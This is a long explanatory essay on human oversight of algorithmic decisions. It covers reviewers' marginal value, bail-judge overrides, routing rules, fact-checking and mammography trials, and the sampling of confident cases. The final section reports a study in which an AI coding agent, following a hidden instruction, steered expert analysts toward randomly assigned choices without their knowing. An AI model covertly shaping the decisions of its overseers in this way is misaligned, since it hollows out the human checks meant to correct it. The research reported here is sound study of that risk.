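The marginal value of the human judgement is the value of both signals together minus the value of the system's alone. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, define the same quantity for what an AI adds to a human. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, point out that it can measure what either adds to the other, and give a way to estimate it. An analyst trains one model to predict the outcome from the system's output, and a second to predict it from the output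 and the human judgement together. The analyst then uses each model's predictions to choose the best action in every case, and the average difference in results is the marginal value. The analyst has to check the models on fresh data, or chance patterns will be mistaken for expertise.

Two weak signals can be very valuable together. In an example from Amin and colleagues, a disease affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70 per cent of cases and raise false alarms for 1 per cent of healthy people. If only one of them has assessed a patient and flags the disease, the chance that the patient has it is 6.5 per cent, which may be too low to justify treatment. If both flag it, the chance is 83.1 per cent.

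That calculation assumes that the doctor's errors are independent of the AI's. If the doctor reads the same ambiguous scan and shares half of the AI's false alarms, the chance of disease after two positive opinions is only about 9 per cent. A second opinion is worth less when the reviewer tends to make mistakes in the same cases as the system. Such a reviewer may be accurate overall and still have a low catch rate.

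Amin and colleagues also model overlap directly. The person and the AI each average a number of equally reliable clues, some of which they share. Turning their formula round to measure the reviewer's contribution, a reviewer with *h* clues, *o* of them shared with a system that has *s* clues, contributes the equivalent of

(*h* − *o*)² / (*h* − *o*²/*s*)

new clues. If the reviewer has 10 clues and the system has 40, the reviewer contributes 10 new clues when they share none, about 2.7 when they share five, and about 0.5 when they share eight. The value falls faster than the number of unshared clues because the reviewer gives one overall opinion, in which old and new evidence are mixed. Asking reviewers what they learned that was not in the file, as well as for their verdict, should preserve more of it.

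People may also fail to benefit from a second source even when it could help them. Amin and colleagues show that someone can decide worse with a second source than without it if they treat its agreement with the first as independent confirmation when both relied on the same evidence.

Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, describe another difficulty, which affects even a perfectly rational decision-maker. Any non-redundant information helps if we know exactly how two sources relate to each other and to the truth, but when we are unsure how good the second source is, we can be confident of a gain only if its errors are not too closely correlated with the first's. They compared human forecasts with those of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.96 on general forecasting questions and 0.22 on predictions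 about 43 social science experiments. A cautious method of combining the forecasts gave no measurable improvement over the adjusted human forecasts on the general questions, and cut the error by less than 3 per cent on the experiments.

A city considering a new reviewer is in a similar position to people who use AI advice. It can quickly learn how often the reviewer agrees with the software, but it takes longer to learn whether the reviewer or the software was right when they disagreed.

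### When outcomes appear for only some decisions

All of these methods require known outcomes, but the decision often prevents some outcomes from being observed. A court can observe whether a released defendant misses a hearing or is arrested again, but not what a detained defendant would have done if released. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that it arises wherever earlier decisions screen people in or out. A bank, for example, never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

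Leaving out cases with missing outcomes biases the comparison. Suppose a judge detains people who seem dangerous for reasons that are not in the record. The released defendants with low risk scores are then safer, on average, than all defendants with low risk scores, so an algorithm assessed only on those released looks better than it is. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that the problem is worse when the decision-maker has information that the algorithm lacks. That is also when a human reviewer is most likely to be useful.

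Missing outcomes can make a comparison between reviewers and an algorithm almost meaningless. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges who could override an algorithm. They could not observe how detained defendants would have behaved if released. When they allowed for every possibility, from all of these defendants misbehaving to none, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0 to 98 per cent.

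They narrowed this range by using the fact that, within a given shift, the court assigned defendants to judges almost at random, so the judges faced similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone, and their cases show roughly how the whole group behaves when free. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, then extended the trend to a release rate of 100 per cent. They repeated this for defendants below each risk score to estimate how much misconduct would occur if the court released only those defendants.

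Anyone setting up a review role can prepare for this test by randomly assigning similar cases to reviewers from the first day. This takes little extra work, and the decisions themselves aren't random. It also helps to follow up cases after both kinds of decision. In the bleeding study, researchers could see which of the patients sent home by doctors came back, so the study could include those sent home.

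Sometimes no one can ever observe the outcome. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies predictions of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine which patients' recovery can be observed. It separates patients with known outcomes from the others, and for the others it uses experts' estimates of what would have happened. This is better than dropping those patients, but experts who share the reviewers' training may share their mistakes.

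### What happened when people could override

Angelova and her colleagues analysed 37,855 cases decided by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. For each defendant, the judges received a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain. They overrode 12 per cent of the recommendations to release and 54 per cent of the recommendations to detain. The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so that judges would not look less skilled just for being more lenient.

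About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and 10 per cent did better. An estimated 69 per cent did worse than a random rule that released the same share of defendants. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. The estimates have wide margins of error, especially the comparison with the random rule, but the main result held when the researchers changed the method of extrapolation or the definition of misconduct.

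Judges' results in the first half of their cases predicted their results in the second half, so the 10 per cent were not merely lucky. Skilled and less skilled judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and used its inputs in similar ways, but they differed in how they used other information. In a survey, the skilled judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the others put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

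These judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes and included few questions. The study is therefore strong evidence about quick decisions made on paper with a few facts the algorithm didn't use, but weaker evidence about a panel that questions a tenant for half an hour and argues about her answers.

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, provides conditional evidence that a judge made better decisions than a risk assessment would have made alone. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases in which chance determined whether the judge saw the assessment. Seeing it made the judge agree with its recommendation more often, by 5.6 percentage points, but did not significantly improve the decisions. The researchers also calculated bounds on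 how the recommendations would have performed alone, and found that following them would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did. They could say with confidence that the judge was better only if an unnecessary demand for bail was at least 1.78 times as harmful as releasing someone who was then arrested for a new crime. At lower ratios, it was unclear whether the judge or the recommendations were better.

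The two studies made different comparisons. The Wisconsin researchers compared the judge's decisions with the tool's recommendations as written, which were harsher. Angelova and her colleagues held the release rate fixed and compared how well judges and the algorithm ranked defendants by risk. A tool could rank people better than a judge does and still do worse in the Wisconsin comparison because its cut-off was too strict. If so, the remedy would be to change the cut-off rather than add a reviewer. The Wisconsin results are also provisional, since they cover about 40 per cent of the cases in the trial.

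Experiments outside the courts also found that adding a person to a better system can make results worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23. When the person was better than the AI, the combination beat the person alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

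One set of experiments used the same design for several tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time and the AI alone 73 per cent, but the two together were right only 69 per cent of the time. When identifying birds, people scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. Researchers suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

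Newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but did worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.35, the latter figure based on only 171 results. Results were better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, but the experiments differed in too many ways to show that this was the cause. The researchers hand-checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process, so extraction errors could remain.

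These averages cover very different tasks, and some combinations succeed. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found gains that people could not have got just by adopting the AI's answers. But in most systems in the 2024 analysis, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision, as in many review roles. If the system is already more accurate than the proposed reviewers, an organisation should expect their overrides to make decisions worse unless it has specific evidence otherwise. Passing ExpertTest is only part of that evidence. The emergency doctors had information that the score lacked, but the test doesn't show that letting them overrule the score would improve admission decisions.

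### What to do if reviewers add nothing

If the sample was large enough to trust a negative result, the next step is to find out what information the reviewers had. Reviewers who only reread the system's inputs may need to make a phone call, visit the site or talk to the person affected. The city could have reviewers do this in a few hundred cases and run the test again.

When reviewers have new facts but use them badly, the city can change how those facts enter the decision. The housing officer could record what the tenant told her and any supporting evidence, and a fixed rule could determine how much that information counts. The city could also limit overrides to particular grounds, such as a document the software never received. Angelova and her colleagues suggest teaching judges to focus on the factors that the best judges use. Choosing only the best reviewers is harder, because even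 with dozens of judges and thousands of cases, the study's estimates were generally too imprecise to rate each judge reliably.

Before removing people altogether, an organisation should check where the system's information comes from. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) warns that a clinical model's accuracy may partly reflect judgements clinicians have already made. If a doctor orders an unusual blood test because a patient looks ill, the order can help a model predict illness. Someone reviewing the model's output may then add nothing, but only because the model already draws on the doctor's judgement.

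If none of this helps, the organisation should not give people the power to override in order to improve accuracy. It may still want a human decision for other reasons, such as giving a hearing to a tenant who may lose her home. Alur and colleagues say that a negative result is not a recommendation to automate, because there are often moral reasons to prefer a human decision-maker. Some decisions also have several legitimate aims. Bail judges in the city Angelova studied could lawfully consider only the risk of misconduct, but a sentencing judge may weigh other things that a test of predictions doesn't measure.

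An officer whose job is to hear tenants may need only the power to pause a cut while she looks for new evidence. If the city also wants her to make the final decision, it should estimate how many extra wrong decisions that will cause and give the estimate to the council, which has to approve the arrangement.

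## Choosing which cases go to a person

Suppose the city has tested its housing officers and found that their phone calls to tenants bring in facts the software lacks. It still lacks the resources to have them phone everyone, so it needs a routing rule to determine which cases the system settles alone and which go to a person. Under a poor rule, a good officer spends most of her week confirming decisions that were already right.

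### The rule as a calculation

A case should go to a person when the expected loss from the system alone exceeds the expected loss after review plus the cost of the review. Expected loss is the harm of each possible mistake multiplied by its probability. Let *p* be the chance that the system is wrong about this particular case, and *r* the cost of reviewing it. As before, *c* is the catch rate, *f* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer overturns, *M* the harm of a missed error and *K* the harm of a false override. The system alone loses *p* × *M* on average. With review, the loss is

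*p* × (1 − *c*) × *M* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *K* + *r*

The three terms are the errors the reviewer misses, the correct decisions she spoils and her time. Review is worthwhile when

*p* > (*r* + *f* × *K*) / (*c* × *M* + *f* × *K*)

Suppose a reviewer catches 60 per cent of errors and overturns 2 per cent of correct outputs. If a missed error does £500 of harm, a false override does £100 and a review costs £10, the city should refer any case with more than about a 4 per cent chance of error. If a missed error does £5,000 of harm, the threshold falls to 0.4 per cent. But if the reviewer catches only 10 per cent of errors, the threshold for a £500 error rises to 23 per cent. Even a case with a 20 per cent chance of error would then not be worth referring, because the reviewer would probably miss the error.

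When the number of reviewers is fixed, time spent on one case is unavailable for others. A practical rule is therefore to rank cases by the harm that an hour of review would prevent, and work down the list until the hours run out.

### A thousand cases

In an invented example, a system assigns high confidence to its decisions in 900 of 1,000 cases, and 1 per cent of those decisions are wrong. It assigns low confidence to its decisions in the other 100, and 30 per cent of those are wrong.

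| | Errors in 900 confident cases | Errors in 100 uncertain cases | Total errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No review | 9 | 30 | 39 |
| Careful review of the uncertain cases | 9 | 15 | 24 |
| The same hours spread over all cases | 17 | 28 | 45 |

Careful review halves the errors in the uncertain group. For instance, reviewers might catch 18 of the 30 errors and wrongly change three of the 70 correct decisions, leaving 15 errors. At 20 minutes a case, reviewing all 100 cases takes about 33 hours.

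Spreading those hours over all 1,000 cases leaves two minutes for each. If reviewers then catch 10 per cent of errors and overturn 1 per cent of correct decisions, they remove about four errors and add nearly ten, so the city would have made fewer errors without review.

Hiring ten times as many reviewers wouldn't necessarily help. The confident cases have the same 1 per cent error rate as the clerk's payments, so false overrides could again outnumber the errors caught. Reviewers who caught 60 per cent of the errors would still add more than they removed if they overturned more than about 0.6 per cent of the correct decisions. Sending the reviewer only the doubtful cases also raises the share of errors in her pile from 3.9 to 30 per cent, which should make it easier for her to keep looking for them.

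### Grounds for referral

Most routing rules start by using the system's own confidence as an estimate of *p*. The estimate is only useful if the system is calibrated, meaning that about 70 per cent of the cases it rates at 70 per cent turn out that way. Engineers can often correct a badly calibrated score by grouping past cases by score and replacing each score with the share of its group that turned out to be true.

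Even a calibrated score reflects only the facts the system has. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) models a person and a machine that see different features of a case, so each groups together cases the other could tell apart. In one example, a traveller decides whether to let an AI agent book a flight. The agent may not have her employer's travel rules, and she may not know how prices are moving. Whoever does the routing, person or machine, can use only the information they have. The city's software may give a tenant's case a 99 per cent confidence score because no field in her file records where her brother sleeps on weekdays.

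Unfamiliar inputs need a separate check. Software trained on flats may give a confident answer about a houseboat, but that confidence rests on cases unlike this one. Engineers can measure how far a case lies from the training data and refer it to a person if the distance is large. This will also refer some unusual cases that the software would have decided correctly, so people with uncommon living arrangements will wait longer for decisions.

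Mistakes do more harm when they can't be reversed, so an eviction should go to a person at a much lower chance of error than a late letter. But high stakes don't make the reviewer any better at spotting the error. If she can't improve the decision, pausing the eviction for two weeks so the tenant can object may protect the tenant more than her approval does.

Disagreement between two systems is a good reason to refer a case to a person when the systems tend to make different mistakes. Two models trained on the same records will often make the same mistakes, which comparing them won't reveal. Breast screening uses disagreement between radiologists and AI in this way. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) introduces a French study in which AI rechecks mammograms that radiologists had passed as normal or benign. *Can AI Risk Prediction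 Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports a trial among women with negative mammograms whom an AI system rated at high risk. The rate of "early detection failure" was more than five times lower among those who had an extra MRI scan than among the others.

When the person affected requests a review, she may know something the system doesn't, which makes an error more likely and gives the reviewer a better chance of finding it. She may also be owed a hearing whatever the calculation shows. But a rule that relies only on requests will miss errors that nobody contests.

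### Learning the rule from data

In "learning to defer", also known as algorithmic triage, engineers train a model both to decide cases and to choose which ones to send to an expert. The training penalises the model's mistakes and the expert's mistakes on the cases it sends. The model therefore learns to send cases where the expert has done better than it would, which may not be the cases it is most likely to get wrong.

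When a person instead decides which cases to hand to the machine, its designer can tailor it to those cases. If travellers never use the booking agent for business trips, its designer can retrain it for holidays and let its business bookings get worse. Greenwood and colleagues show that the best machine for such a partnership can perform far better in it than the machine that is most accurate alone. Finding the best machine is computationally hard in general, but in their simulations, repeated retraining on the cases people handed over often came close.

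Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) object in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* that triage methods treat people's behaviour as fixed. A reviewer who knows she gets only the doubtful cases may change what she expects and how hard she works. In the August 2026 version, they propose measuring how people respond to the AI's estimate and basing the triage rule on the results.

Their central quantity is *V*(*x*), the probability that a person classifies a case correctly after seeing a calibrated AI estimate *x* that the answer is "true". If the AI decides alone, it picks the likelier answer and is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. To get the most correct answers, the designer should send a case to a person when

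*V*(*x*) ≥ max(*x*, 1 − *x*)

If reviews are free and both kinds of mistake do equal harm, the routing rule sends a case to a person when she would be at least as accurate as the AI after seeing its answer. A perfectly rational person would always meet this condition, since she could at worst copy the AI. Automation improves accuracy only because real people sometimes do worse than the AI even after seeing its answer.

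Once the designer knows *V*, they can predict the results of rules that nobody has tried. The prediction assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on its wording or which other cases they receive.

### The fact-checking experiment

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on statements drawn from Wikipedia, about 65 per cent of them true. Each of 1,501 online participants judged 30 statements in July 2024, taking 47 seconds per statement on average. They saw an estimate from GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model. Participants could search the web, but GPT-4o had no internet access. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance of a larger prize.

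Participants were right 73.5 per cent of the time, almost the same as the AI's 73.3 per cent, but their accuracy relative to the AI's varied widely between cases. When the AI gave a statement a 50 per cent chance of being true, which is no better than chance, people were right 62 per cent of the time. When its estimate was below 33 per cent or above 69 per cent, they would have done better to copy it. They also spent about 40 per cent less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when its estimate was 50 per cent.

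The researchers used these results to design rules for a second stage and predict their results. In that stage, in September 2024, another 2,000 people each judged 40 statements, eight under each of five policies.

| Policy | Statements the AI settled alone | What people saw for the rest | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Full disclosure with automation | Estimates below 0.33 or above 0.69 | The AI's estimate | 75.1% | 74.9% |
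| No disclosure with automation | Estimates up to 0.39 or from 0.68 | Only that 57% of such statements are true | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| Stoplight | None | One of three average estimates | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| Full disclosure, no automation | None | The AI's estimate | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| No disclosure, no automation | None | Only that 65% of all statements are true | 67.3% | 68.9% |

Automating the cases where the AI was confident and giving people the uncertain ones worked best, beating the AI alone by 1.6 percentage points and showing people the AI's estimate for every statement by 2.6. It also cut human time per statement by more than half, averaged over all statements. Showing people the AI's estimate for the uncertain cases made almost no difference, because an estimate near 50 per cent gives them very little information.

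The largest error in the predictions was underestimating how well people would do without any AI help. They probably did better than expected because statements that were easy for the AI were also easier for them. Cases that software refers to a person are likewise likely to be harder for people, so a city that measures its officers' accuracy on ordinary cases will probably overestimate their accuracy on the cases its software finds difficult.

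People's main mistake was trusting their own judgment too much. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29 per cent were true. Correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by an estimated 1.7 points, while correcting their neglect of the AI's estimate would have added only 0.1.

### A better AI leaves people less to add

The researchers then replaced GPT-4o's estimates with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2026, on 5,000 of the statements. They assumed that people would respond to a given estimate as they had in 2024, rather than running the experiment again.

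| AI system | AI alone | People decide everything, seeing the AI's estimate | Best routing rule | Share sent to people |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 73.3% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 86.4% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

The best rule still sends people 139 of every 1,000 statements, but their review raises accuracy by only about 0.4 percentage points. At 47 seconds per statement, the reviews would take nearly two hours and correct about four answers. This rule maximises accuracy and ignores reviewers' time. If it gave that time a realistic weight, many of the 139 would go back to the AI. Having people decide everything would now make the results clearly worse.

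Even the small remaining gain is uncertain. The researchers checked 20 of the statements on which Sol disagreed with the database and judged the database wrong or ambiguous in 12. Sol's true accuracy is therefore probably well above 86.4 per cent, and some of the apparent value of human judgement may come from errors in the database.

The experiment is weak evidence about expert rulings. The participants were untrained, spent less than a minute on each statement and were judging facts that somebody could look up, whereas a housing panel questions the tenant and may have to choose between two defensible readings of a rule. Experts may also make different kinds of errors. In a 2023 study by Agarwal and other colleagues, radiologists gave about the right weight to their own evidence but too little to the AI. The cut-offs of 0.33 and 0.69 therefore shouldn't be copied elsewhere. The method transfers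 better, because any organisation with known outcomes can measure how accurate its reviewers are at each level of system confidence. It may find that they help only within a narrow range of confidence levels.

### Mammograms with one reader or two

The Swedish MASAI trial tested a routing rule on real patients, with expert reviewers. In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard procedure or to one in which AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10; the AI never cleared or recalled anyone by itself.

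*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the AI group needed 44 per cent fewer readings than the standard group. Radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the standard group, with almost the same number of false alarms (772 and 765). Only 7.2 per cent of the mammograms in the AI group scored 10.

The latest results cover interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after a woman's mammogram has been judged normal. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes this as 12 per cent fewer, 82 compared with 93, and says that many Swedish regions have begun to adopt the method. Chance could easily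 explain the difference, since the data are compatible with anything from 35 per cent fewer interval cancers to 18 per cent more. That range narrowly met the trial's goal of ruling out an increase above 20 per cent. There is stronger evidence that screening caught more cancers with AI. It found 80.5 per cent of them in the AI group and 73.8 per cent in the standard group. In both groups, it correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of women without cancer.

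The routing rule may not be the reason the AI group found more cancers. Radiologists in that group also saw the risk score and, for scores of 8 and above, marks showing suspicious areas the AI had found. The trial tested the routing rule and these aids together, so it can't separate their effects. It does show that a programme can remove nearly half of the readings without finding fewer cancers, provided the radiologists doing the remaining readings have these aids.

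*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023), an earlier safety analysis of the first 40,000 women in the AI group, shows how the radiologists spent their time.

| Risk score | Mammograms | Readers | Cancers found | Mammograms per cancer found |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | about 5,100 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 212 |
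| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 14 |

At Lång and colleagues' assumed rate of 50 mammograms an hour, radiologists spent about 600 hours on the lowest band, or 100 hours for each cancer found. In a programme short of radiologists, those hours might save more lives elsewhere. Yao and Chae describe a Norwegian study of past screening scans, which estimated that sending radiologists only the high-risk scans could cut human reading by about 70 per cent but miss 2.7 per cent of the cancers screening had found.

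Removing the last reader would also remove one way to take account of information outside the image, such as a lump or another symptom, which women in the trial could report. Symptoms accounted for 114 of the 440 recalls among mammograms scoring 1 to 9, but only 11 of the 416 among those scoring 10. A rule based on the image alone would need a separate process for women who report symptoms. In the trial, mammograms the software failed to score, about 0.7 per cent of the total, received the standard reading.

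The system flagged about 1 per cent of mammograms as extra high risk. Radiologists were told to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 39 per cent of them. In the safety analysis, 136 of the 189 flagged women they recalled had cancer. Recalling every flagged woman would have added about 300 recalls to the 861 the radiologists made.

### How a routing rule fails

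The most serious failure is that no one reviews the errors the system makes with high confidence. In the example of 1,000 cases, careful review cuts the number of errors from 39 to 24, but nine of those 24 are in cases that no person sees. Better review of the uncertain cases would make those nine a larger share of the remaining errors.

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a study of past Norwegian mammograms, found that about 55 per cent of interval cancers had scored below 10. The scores included those from the version of the software used in MASAI. Many of these cancers were probably not visible at the time, since earlier studies found highly suspicious signs in only 20 to 30 per cent of the previous mammograms. Screening programmes eventually learn about interval cancers, because the women become ill and a cancer registry records the diagnosis.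 But if software confidently and wrongly cuts a tenant's benefit, the tenant may borrow money or move in with relatives, and the city may never learn of the mistake.

Thresholds also change with staffing. Suppose illness cuts the 33 hours of review to 20. Reviewers can now handle only 60 of the 100 uncertain cases, so a manager raises the threshold until the queue fits. Total errors rise from 24 to 30, but the monthly figures still show that reviewers saw every case above the threshold. Raising the threshold can be the right decision when time is short, but whoever does it should have to record the expected number of extra errors and get approval from someone accountable for the harm.

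A software update can change which cases go to a person even if the threshold stays the same. In the Norwegian study, the older version gave 87.1 per cent of screen-detected cancers the top score of 10, and the newer one gave it to 93.5 per cent, so the rule "send every 10 to two readers" would select different cases under each version. The MASAI researchers plan to store the trial's mammograms so that they can run new versions on cases with known outcomes. A city could similarly test an update on a few thousand old benefit decisions before installing it.

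Referrals tend to grow because, after each embarrassing error, someone adds a ground for referral that would have caught it, and people are reluctant to remove grounds later. Suppose the queue in the example grows from 100 cases to 300 because the city adds 200 cases in which the system was confident. Each case now gets less than seven minutes. If the catch rate falls from 60 to 40 per cent and reviewers overturn correct decisions as often as before, the total rises to about 38 errors, almost as many as with no review. To prevent this, the city can record the ground for each referral and how often review correctly changed the result, then drop the grounds that rarely help.

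The number of cases sent for further review doesn't always grow. The MASAI researchers worried that radiologists reading alone would become anxious and send more mammograms to a consensus meeting, where two colleagues decide together. But the rate of referral to these meetings was similar in both groups, at 3.8 per cent with AI and 3.7 per cent with standard screening.

### Sampling the cases nobody would see

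The way to find hidden errors is to send reviewers a random sample of the cases that the rule would leave to the system. The selection must be random because appeals reveal only the errors people noticed, and a second AI finds only the errors it can recognise. The MRI trial, for instance, cannot show how many cancers there were among women whom both the radiologists and the AI rated as low risk.

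Suppose the city handles 1,000 cases a month and draws ten of the 900 confident ones for review. At 20 minutes each, this adds about three hours of work a month and yields 120 reviewed cases a year. If 1 per cent of confident decisions are wrong, the year's sample has a 70 per cent chance of containing at least one error. If the rate has risen to 3 per cent, the chance is 97 per cent. When a sample contains no errors, the true rate is probably below roughly three divided by the number of cases. A sample of 300 with no errors therefore suggests an error rate below 1 per cent.

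The sample catches very few errors, about one a year in this example. Its purpose is to estimate how many there are, which requires more care than ordinary review. Suppose reviewers catch 60 per cent of errors and wrongly object to 4 per cent of correct decisions. In a sample of 300 cases with three real errors, they would raise about 14 objections, only two of them justified. If the city counted every objection as an error, its estimate of the software's error rate would be almost five times too high. Someone should establish the facts independently in every sampled case, including those where the reviewer agreed with the system.

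Reviewers should receive the sampled cases in their normal queue, without a label. If they know the software was confident, they may look less closely, as the fact-checkers did. Mixing the cases also lets the city measure how well reviewers do on cases where the software was confident. The city needs this information to recalculate the threshold when the software or the staff change.

The city can sample serious decisions more heavily as long as it corrects for this when estimating the total number of errors. If it checks one in five high-confidence decisions to end a tenancy and one in 100 small adjustments, it should count each error in the first group as five and each error in the second as 100. It should check the sampled tenancy decisions before they take effect, so that a tenant can keep her home if the decision was wrong.

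If 1 per cent of decisions are wrong, a monthly sample of ten cases will contain no errors in about nine months out of ten. A manager who needs to free up three hours will be tempted to cancel the sample, so the city should set its minimum size in the same document as the routing rule and require the same approval to change either.

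## Keeping the reviewer's judgement independent of the system

Suppose the routing rule works, and the dispute about the tenant's brother reaches the housing panel. The panel has a whole afternoon for that week's three cases, so approval fatigue is not the problem. The tenant's file runs to 80 pages, and on page 61 a neighbour writes that the brother leaves every Sunday night. The software has picked out the 12 pages it rates most relevant, leaving out page 61. It has summarised them, put the question as "Has the tenant shown that her brother lives elsewhere?" and recommended cutting the benefit. The panel reads only those 12 pages, argues for an hour and agrees to the cut without having seen the neighbour's statement.

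The panel was careful, but the software had chosen the evidence it saw and framed the question it answered. Asking the panel "Has the city shown that he lives there?" would have shifted the burden of proof to the city and might have saved the benefit, even with the same 12 pages of evidence.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that a laboratory analyser gives a doctor data to interpret, while an AI system gives her an interpretation. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) takes a related distinction from Baum and Laux. Reviewer and system are "complementary" if each forms a judgement independently, and "hybrid" if the reviewer's judgement partly consists of the system's way of representing the case. A hybrid reviewer has less independent judgement to check the system against.

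### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A boss who knows little about the options will often accept a subordinate's proposal. In those cases the subordinate has real authority, even though the boss could have refused.

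In a simple version of their model, the boss learns enough to pick her own favourite option with probability *E*, and the subordinate learns enough to propose one with probability *e*. The chance that the subordinate's favourite is also the boss's is *α*. If the boss accepts proposals whenever she is uninformed, she gets her favourite option with probability

*E* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × *α*

and the subordinate has real authority with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*.

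Here the panel is the boss and the software is the subordinate. The software always has a proposal, so *e* is 1. If the panel forms its own view in 20 per cent of cases, the software's proposal decides the other 80 per cent. That may be fine if *α*, the chance that the software proposes what a fully informed panel would choose, is high. If *α* is 90 per cent, the panel still gets the right result in 92 per cent of cases. Forming its own view in 30 per cent of cases would add only one percentage point, but would add five if *α* were 50 per cent.

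So a panel with good software has little reason to investigate, and deferring can be sensible. The danger is that *α* falls, perhaps after an update, while the panel continues to defer. The model also assumes that a boss knows when she is deferring, which may not be true of real reviewers.

### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that when experts delegate work to an AI agent, the agent writes the code and runs the numbers, and the expert still makes the decisions that matter. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, the paper behind that summary, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026) tested this assumption on 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect.

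Each participant analysed data from a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advice service for its members. They worked with Claude Code for about an hour to estimate how much the service raised productivity, then recommended either extending it to all farms or ending it. The analysis required four decisions, each with two defensible options. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes these decisions and the final recommendation.

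| Decision | Option | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences in their levels | Compare changes over time (difference-in-differences) |
| Which farms to assess | The full membership | Enrolled farms only |
| How to weight farms | By production | Equally |
| What to recommend | End the service | Extend it |

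For every participant and every decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had a hidden instruction to make the best honest case for that option. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the study, adds that the agent was instructed not to falsify data and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. Participants did not know about the coin flips.

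On the four analytical decisions, people chose the option the agent favoured 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. The paper's main measure is how much more often people chose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. That difference was 72 percentage points. If nobody picked an option just to defy the agent, the coin toss that set which option the agent favoured determined about 72 per cent of the choices. In the other 28 per cent, people would have chosen the same option anyway, and the agent favoured that option half the time. Adding that 14 per cent to the 72 gives 86.

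KIberblick reports that in 77 per cent of decisions the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position, and that in 39 per cent the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Many participants probably had no initial view. But of those who had already taken a side, 60 per cent switched when the agent favoured the other one. According to Herdağdelen and colleagues, that was 53 percentage points more than when the agent agreed with them.

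The coin had less effect on the final recommendation. When the agent favoured extending the service, people recommended extending it 17 percentage points more often, a difference that chance could explain (*p* = 0.069). The agent's preference also made people 23 percentage points more likely to make a recommendation that contradicted their own estimate, but the evidence for this was weaker still (*p* = 0.110). With 50 participants, the study could easily have missed a real effect of this size.

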